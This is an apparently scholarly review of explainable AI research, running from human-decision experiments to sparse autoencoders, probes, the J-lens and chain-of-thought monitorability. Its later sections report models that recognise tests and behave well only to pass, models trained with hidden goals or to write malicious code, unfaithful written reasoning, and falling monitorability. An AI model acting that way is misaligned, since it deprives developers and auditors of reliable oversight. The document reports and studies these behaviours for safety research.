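*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared AI predictions with and without explanations on two real datasets. The predictions generally made people more accurate, but the explanations had no clear additional benefit, even though participants were well below perfect accuracy.

Two experiments published in 2021 became the standard references. Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, as explanation A does in the table.

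Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants had a readable model, meaning they could see how it calculated its estimate, and others did not. Those who saw a readable model with few features were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is a problem for Rudin's view that people should use readable models for important decisions, but it doesn't refute her, because a specialist who studies a model before anyone uses it has more time than a participant who has to price one apartment after another.

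Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of catching its mistakes. In their five studies, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did reduce overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

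The maze probably shows explanations at their best, because a person can check a proposed route by seeing whether it runs into a wall. A loan officer who sees that income contributed 0.5 to a refusal has no similar way to check whether the applicant would have repaid. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart shows only how the model reached its prediction, so the officer still has to judge whether the prediction is true.

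### A small average benefit

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, participants chose between categories, and each condition had its own group of participants. The comparison between advice with explanations and advice alone covered 7,706 people.

Haag measured the benefit as a standardised mean difference, which is roughly

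(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means that explanations raise accuracy by 0.9 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
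| The same, in the most reliable studies | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in the least reliable studies | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution against advice alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples against advice alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals against advice alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit of a system that explains its predictions therefore comes from the predictions. The small additional gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Without the four highest-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

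The differences between types of explanation were not significant either. Feature attribution was the only type with a clearly positive result, but the other two types have such wide intervals that they could be just as good. These results don't support the hope that replacing SHAP charts with counterfactuals would fix explainable AI.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task and on how well the explanation suits it. That is plausible, but his results only partly support it. When he removed five unusual estimates from the comparison with advice alone, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average effect was still only 0.10. The remaining studies look much like repeated measurements of one small effect. If explanations help a lot with some tasks, these experiments include few such tasks.

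The analysis also covers only accuracy. It leaves out studies that gave people explanations after a task to help them with the next one, so it cannot show how much people learn from explanations over time.

### Learning whether the AI was right

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 74 studies to compare people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, people working with an AI did worse, and explanations did not change this. This result is compatible with Haag's, because a person can improve with explained advice and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

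Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and attributed the results to how the experiments were designed. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were correct, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that received such feedback.

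Without feedback, people who received AI advice with explanations did clearly worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (effect −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the effect was +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. For participants who got no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how much to trust the AI.

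Their conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. The positive figure comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The figures also compare each pairing of a person and an AI with whichever of the two does better alone, not with AI advice that lacks an explanation.

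Prompt feedback may be hard to provide outside the laboratory. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a three-year loan, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Their idea seems more promising for training, where a radiologist could practise on old scans with known diagnoses.

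### Recent experiments

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The results nearly match the pattern of explanation A in the table and suggest that fluent text can make the problem worse.

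*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance on an AI that used several kinds of data. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when participants received one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when they received separate advice from each kind of data. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect, because the effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between the two. Part of the gain could come from a greater general willingness to follow the AI.

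The clearest positive results come from experiments with people who know the subject. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) includes a medical experiment in which participants judged 50 images. Explanations significantly improved their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the condition. The improvement remained after the researchers controlled for participants' years of experience, computer skills and speed.

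*Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explanations can also help people decide when to delegate to an AI. Specialists made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked became better at judging their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. An experiment that only measures whether people follow advice would miss this benefit, because the explanation helps before there is any advice to follow.

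Specialists may benefit more from explanations because they can compare them with what they know. But expertise does not reliably protect them from AI errors, as the physicians who accepted false AI diagnoses showed. Two encouraging experiments are also too few to outweigh Haag's average.

### Miller's proposal to stop recommending

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies how people explain things to each other, thinks the usual experiment, in which the system recommends an answer and justifies it, gives people the wrong kind of help. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person suggests possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each one.

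A doctor examining a mole might consider melanoma and a harmless growth. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows such evidence for different skin diagnoses, using a measure called weight of evidence. The usual definition is

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here h is the diagnosis being considered, e is something visible in the image, and P(e | h) is the probability of seeing e if the diagnosis is correct. If an irregular border is four times as common in melanomas as in other growths, its weight is log 4, or about 1.4 in favour of melanoma. If it is a quarter as common, the weight is about −1.4, and if it is equally common in both, the weight is zero.

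The main attraction of evaluative AI is that it doesn't give doctors a recommendation they could accept without thinking, but it also means more work for them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation, and suggests evaluative AI for serious decisions by specialists who have time to consider the options. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be best when an organisation has to make decisions at scale.

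The early evidence on Miller's approach is discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which it did not improve decisions. The maze studies suggest this may be because people ignore evidence when it takes too much effort to use. One experiment is not conclusive, but Miller's approach needs the same testing as the methods it would replace.

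Miller wants to keep explainable AI, despite his paper's title. He says that evaluative AI is a form of it, and expects existing tools such as feature importance to supply much of the evidence. He also leaves room for explanations in regulation and scientific discovery, but objects to using them to defend a recommendation.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its 49 authors come from universities and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. They include Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had called explanations for individual patients a false hope, and they thank Rudin for her comments in the acknowledgements. The paper therefore partly restates the earlier criticism, with many more authors.

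Afroogh and colleagues begin with four problems. Explanations do not reliably give people the right amount of trust, they help developers more than the end users they were meant for, they sometimes backfire, and they serve people with little education or digital experience especially badly. In one experiment they cite, people trusted genuine explanations about as much as explanations that contained no useful information.

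Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This shows that the explanations were not enough to protect the clinicians from biased advice, but not that the explanations did harm, because biased advice could lower accuracy on its own.

Afroogh and colleagues trace the symptoms to two paradoxes, two confusions and five false assumptions. The first paradox is the old conflict between complete and understandable explanations. The second extends Rudin's argument about imperfect imitations. If one model only partly explains another, they say, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

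The endless series does not follow, because a lender can compare a simple rule with its black box directly, without a third model, and counterfactuals do not even need a second one. Afroogh and colleagues also define explainable AI to include only explanations that are unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown. This definition rules out counterexamples, because any explanation proven faithful would no longer count as explainable AI.

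A better criticism is that people can confuse different levels of explanation, as when a user reads a statistical score as if the model had a human motive. They can also confuse explaining a model with explaining the world. For example, a lending model might use age only to correct for age's effects on other features. LIME could correctly report that age affects the model's output, and a reader could wrongly conclude that age affects whether people repay.

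The experiments mainly bear on two of the five assumptions: that understanding an algorithm is necessary or useful for trust, and that explanations lead people to trust a system the right amount. The other three concern whether AI reasons like people, whether knowledge comes mainly from computation, and whether AI can produce reliable knowledge without human involvement. These matter less here because someone can use SHAP to look for a fault without believing any of them.

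### Four replacements

Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work to replace explainable AI:

- **Interactive AI.** Specialists work with the system, test its outputs and certify how well it performs. Other people rely on the specialists, much as patients rely on a pharmacist.
- **AI epistemology.** Researchers work out when the output of an AI system counts as scientific knowledge and how to test it.
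- **User-sensible AI.** Developers adapt systems to particular groups, such as children or patients, usually with a professional to interpret the output.
- **Model-centred interpretability.** Developers keep studying how models work, without claiming that the results explain the world or justify a decision to the public.

The first option, certification, is the most useful because it would require evidence that a system works before anyone relies on it, but it could be slow and expensive. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have their own biases, that certification could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could capture the process. A certifier also needs valid evidence about situations that nobody has tested yet, a difficulty that the certification experts in the German-speaking study would recognise.

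The proposed replacements for explainable AI also keep much of it. Model-centred interpretability includes LIME and SHAP as tools for developers. Interactive AI includes Miller's evaluative AI, although Miller considers it explainable AI. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the field.

### Does the conclusion depend on trust?

Afroogh and colleagues judge explainable AI mainly by whether it gives end users the right amount of trust, a choice of goal that greatly affects the verdict. They take this goal from DARPA, which also had other goals, and treat debugging as a secondary benefit outside their main argument.

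If the goal is better joint decisions, much of their criticism stands. Haag's average gain is too small to justify adding explanations to every system by default, and in some experiments people became worse at noticing errors. But because the average effect is still a gain, the evidence better supports testing each explanation before using it than giving up on explanations altogether.

The conclusion does not hold when the goal is to find faults, since explanations revealed the source tag on the horse photographs and the misleading message headers. Afroogh and colleagues do not dispute such uses, and their fourth replacement preserves them.

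Afroogh and colleagues say explanations should let users challenge incorrect decisions, but their replacements for explanations offer little to a borrower who has been refused a loan. A certificate that the lender's model is usually right would not show the borrower which figure to dispute, though a counterfactual might if the lender has checked it against the model.

Their conclusion is therefore strongest for simplified explanations that companies show the public to win trust, because few of the experiments support that use. But this evidence is not enough to justify a call to move beyond the whole field.

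### Those who would reform the field

Other researchers want to repair explainable AI. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list open challenges in their manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, and propose that researchers from several disciplines work on them together. They treat poor evaluation and a poor fit with users' needs as problems to solve within the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want the field to continue, but to set clear goals and tests before developing more methods.

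The manifesto predates the paper by Afroogh and colleagues and so does not respond to it, but Afroogh and colleagues do respond to would-be reformers. They consider the suggestion that specialists could check explanations before users see them, and reply that this is like repairing the walls of a house with bad foundations. They add that a specialist who approves an unfaithful explanation only gives misinformation more authority.

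The second point is a danger if specialists approve whatever sounds right. A specialist can avoid it by testing the explanation against the model, as the developer did by covering the mark in the photograph. Such testing is a form of the interactive verification that Afroogh and colleagues recommend.

They also cite a case described by researchers who want explainable AI to take more account of people and organisations. A system called Kuro was 90% accurate, but only 10% of its intended users engaged with it. Afroogh and colleagues use the case to show that technical improvements are not enough. Reformers can accept this, since it is why they study how people work before designing explanations for them.

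The experiments suggest some things for reformers to try, such as explanations that make an answer quick to check and practice sessions that show when the AI was wrong. They give less support to inventing more types of explanation, because Haag found no clear difference between the types already tested.

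## Explaining large language models from the inside

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with readable models does not help people who need a large language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Their field accounted for about 19% of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, and they disagree about how much it has achieved.

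In June 2026 the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned that people's understanding of AI lags behind what AI can do. Most people in this dispute would accept that, but they disagree about whether analyzing networks piece by piece can close the gap.

They also have a different audience in mind than researchers who explain loan refusals do. Most want to tell developers and auditors whether a model is safe, for example whether it deceives its users.

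### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and each number in the list is called a neuron. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his team found some neurons that stood for a single concept, as researchers had once hoped all of them would, but that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

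A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes in one activation, x, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. It then tries to rebuild the activation from those features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how strongly one feature is present in x. As in Grad-CAM, ReLU removes negative results, so most features can be inactive at any moment. Each column of W_dec is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern of numbers it adds to the activation. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

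L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, with λ setting its price. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the constants are zero. The autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature, and a person has one feature to interpret instead of two.

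A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too small. In the example, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used a penalty that counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Some of their autoencoders had about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

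Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. This is its main attraction, but it also means they have no list of correct features to compare the results with.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly, weakly and not at all, and ask a language model to describe what the activating passages have in common. The model then predicts from the label how strongly new passages will activate the feature. The label's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

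Smith and colleagues warn that the average score over all features can be misleading. An autoencoder could have 999 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and one obscure feature active on half of all tokens. Its average score would be excellent, but the obscure feature would account for more than 80% of the activity. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

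Even a perfect score shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects what the model writes, researchers change its strength and let the model continue from the altered activation:

x′ = x + (a − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's present strength, a is its new strength and dᵢ is the feature's direction. Doubling the third feature in the example from 5 to 10 would change the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and setting it to 0 would turn the feature off. Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. The resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

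This is an experiment, like covering the suspicious mark in a photograph, so it is better evidence than a convincing label. But turning a feature up far above its normal strength shows what it can make the model do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary text.

### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei argues that many of the dangers of AI come from not knowing how it works. A deceptive model might behave well in every test, so testing would not reliably catch it, but looking inside the model might reveal the deception. It might also help developers block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and allow AI to be used in areas such as mortgage lending, where the law requires reasons for decisions.

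He also thinks the problem is solvable. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace how features work together. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

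Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027. But he also expected that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before such a tool is ready. He therefore wants more researchers to join the field, companies to disclose how they use interpretability, and governments to control chip exports so that the research has more time. He does not want governments to require these scans yet, because it is unclear what the rules should be.

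Amodei argues more convincingly that interpretability is urgent than that it is close to succeeding. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would cover at most about 3% of them, and the count does not show how many are labeled correctly. The exercise with planted faults shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since he says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

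### The case that the search is misguided

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published a month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field deserves less money and attention. They compare language models to the weather. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, because they can predict more by studying larger patterns.

Their main argument is that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to cover fully. The model's learned numbers fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation must therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

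This is a good reason not to expect a readable account of a whole model, but it is less persuasive about narrow questions. For example, an auditor may only want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and the answer could be short even for a large model. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that fits thousands of ordinary prompts may still fail on an important unusual one.

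Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointments. Researchers found a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent".

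They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. The essay describes this as the author's own line of work, so both essays recommend methods their writers have a stake in.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Google DeepMind's change of priorities as evidence, but two versions of their essay describe it differently. The newsletter edition says DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website says DeepMind was giving lower priority only to sparse autoencoders, which matches what the DeepMind team had announced.

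### Sparse autoencoders against a simple classifier

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published mostly negative results from testing whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not. The task they chose was detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. It resembles the logistic regressions that lenders use, except that its inputs come from inside a language model. The other probe could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected it to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

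They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as a request for synonyms. The linear probe had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on the test prompts. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

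Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the standard autoencoder and by 0.039 with the one adapted to chat. On familiar prompts, it fell by less than 0.003. Rudin's objection that an imitation must differ from the original somewhere applies to autoencoders too, and here the difference lowered the score most on unfamiliar prompts, which are the most important ones for a safety monitor to catch.

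Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such simple concept. Their test also suits linear probes, because a developer can train a probe only after deciding what to look for and collecting labelled examples. The test does little to show whether a method can find problems nobody has thought of.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too.

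Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets. Logistic regression did better on average than the autoencoder probes in every setting they tried. Adding autoencoder probes to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, and simpler methods could also find accidental patterns like the question marks. The researchers note that each earlier success came from studying a single example, and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

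The researchers had hoped for a different result. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong simple method to compare them with. Bias against autoencoders is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

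*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features by using artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a structure that is easier or harder to recover, but the result makes it risky to treat a feature with a sensible label as one of the model's own concepts.

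### DeepMind's move to practical goals

The Google DeepMind team had once been much more hopeful. In an earlier progress update, it named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. By 2025 Nanda had concluded that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, Wiblin writes in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda. In the interview, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes".

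In late 2025, the team set out a new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead choose a practical safety problem, try the simplest methods first and measure success on a task with a clear result. Nanda (2025) also presented this approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual pre-release tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction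 while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This benefit came from working with a model's internals, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are wrong if they mean that such work has produced nothing useful. But the method that worked best needed only one pair of prompts and no autoencoder, and it is similar to the representation engineering they recommend. Google DeepMind accepts that much of its new work is not mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

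The 8% is also hard to interpret, because subtracting a direction might remove the model's awareness of the test, or it might disturb the model in some other way that makes it behave worse. Google DeepMind says that distinguishing these two effects is a core difficulty.

The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good at uncovering things nobody expected, such as a hidden goal or a model's plans for later words. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks collecting examples of it works better. It also regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but wants people to judge it by practical results instead of reconstruction error.

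One task it recommends is to train a hidden goal into a model and ask other researchers, who do not know the goal, to find it. Like the planted faults in the census data, this gives the experiment a known answer. It also comes close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues ask of explainability research generally. However, a hidden goal may be easier to find in a model that was trained to have it than in one that developed it by itself.

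### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to match the emotions in the photographs. The scanner had recorded so many spots that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and showed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then looked for links between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several links passed the usual test of statistical significance. This is unsurprising, because if researchers check 1,000 links that do not exist, about 50 will pass by chance. A standard correction would remove most of these false positives.

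The correction does not solve everything. A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment with some success, probably because a random network still gives different words different numbers, so the probe itself can learn which words are positive. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network computed the sentiment or uses it.

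The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in networks with random weights. The 2018 randomisation tests exposed the same weakness in some heat maps. Training may still add many real features, so this result does not show that every feature in a trained network is an illusion. To find out whether training does add them, researchers need to know how much better a method does on the trained network than on random ones.

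*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely comparing a trained network with randomised ones. If researchers repeat an analysis on 20 randomised networks and the trained network gives a stronger result than all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. Many such checks need little computation because they do not require training another model.

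A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. The paper scores an explanation e by its average error on a set of questions about the network:

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

Here q(C) is the network's true answer to question q, such as what it would output if someone turned off a component. Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, D measures the difference between the two, and E averages over the questions. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, the questions cannot show which is right.

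A network can have two routes to the same output. Turning off either one changes nothing, because the other takes over, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Turning off both would reveal the mistake, but the researcher would first have to suspect that a second route exists. Experiments that turn features down are therefore less conclusive than they seem.

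The paper takes a pragmatic position but allows exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. This includes the kind of work for which Google DeepMind still favours sparse autoencoders. But the paper also warns that a practical benchmark can mislead unless researchers compare the result with that of a random network.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives the optimists their best recent evidence. The researchers, from Anthropic, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use, now or later. They tested it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

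The lens uses gradients, as the simplest heat maps do, but it starts from an activation inside the network instead of the pixels of an image:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

h is the activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer. The gradient measures how a small change in h affects h_final, both for the same token and for later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects that occur only in a particular context. W_U is the table the model already uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

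In one test, the researchers told the model to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

The researchers also tested whether these directions cause the model's answers. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this with other categories and compared three kinds of swap, all of the same size.

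| What the researchers swapped | New concept reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of a concept's full representation that J-lens directions can build | 59% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% |

The middle row is striking because that part typically accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation. The remaining 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the model from rebuilding the concept in the J-lens directions.

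Some of this success follows from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. Experiments that change the model's reasoning are more convincing. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish text. The model then output "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked for the country's currency before the euro. When it only had to continue the text, its output was still in Spanish.

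The swap therefore left some of the model's information about the language unchanged. The patterns the lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. The lens also works poorly on concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. An auditor who finds nothing alarming in its list of words has learned little about the rest of the model's activations.

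The lens can still suggest where to look. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise a test, and suppressing the representations of those words could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Nanda, whose team works for a competitor. He reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. He expects the lens to be moderately useful to auditors for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He now views the evidence more hopefully, but still judges a method by whether it helps with a practical task.

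Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to thoughts that people can consciously access. How well the lens works does not depend on whether that comparison holds.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest kind of model explanation to read, and Google DeepMind lists reading it among the simple methods researchers should try first. But a model produces its reasoning the same way it produces any other text, so the reasoning can be sensible without describing how the model reached its answer.

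*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from earlier studies that models' explanations of their own reasoning are often unfaithful. In one of those studies, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Earlier work at Anthropic, which Dehaene and colleagues cite, found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

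Written reasoning still has an advantage over the program that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which justifies its answer afterwards. A model that reasons first can use what it has written to produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others, so a finding about one task may not apply to another.

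A model's reasoning can also be useful for supervision without being complete, because someone watching for misconduct needs only enough of it to notice a warning sign. Researchers call this property monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The admission is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

A decline in monitorability is also a problem for the strategy of trying simple methods first, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the simplest. It makes tools such as linear probes and the J-lens more valuable, but developers would have to test those tools on the new model too, since they may not work as they did on an older one.

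### Which earlier criticisms still apply

Several objections to SHAP and heat maps also apply to features found inside language models. A sensible label can persuade people even if it is wrong, and researchers can find plausible features in a network that has learned nothing. Incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour, just as SHAP and LIME can disagree. A suspicious feature can start a useful investigation, but failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

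Other objections are much weaker here. A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a model's output but not what the model detected in them, whereas a feature label or a J-lens reading at least names a concept that researchers can test. Researchers can also change an activation directly and observe the output, so the disputes over how SHAP should fill in missing features do not arise.

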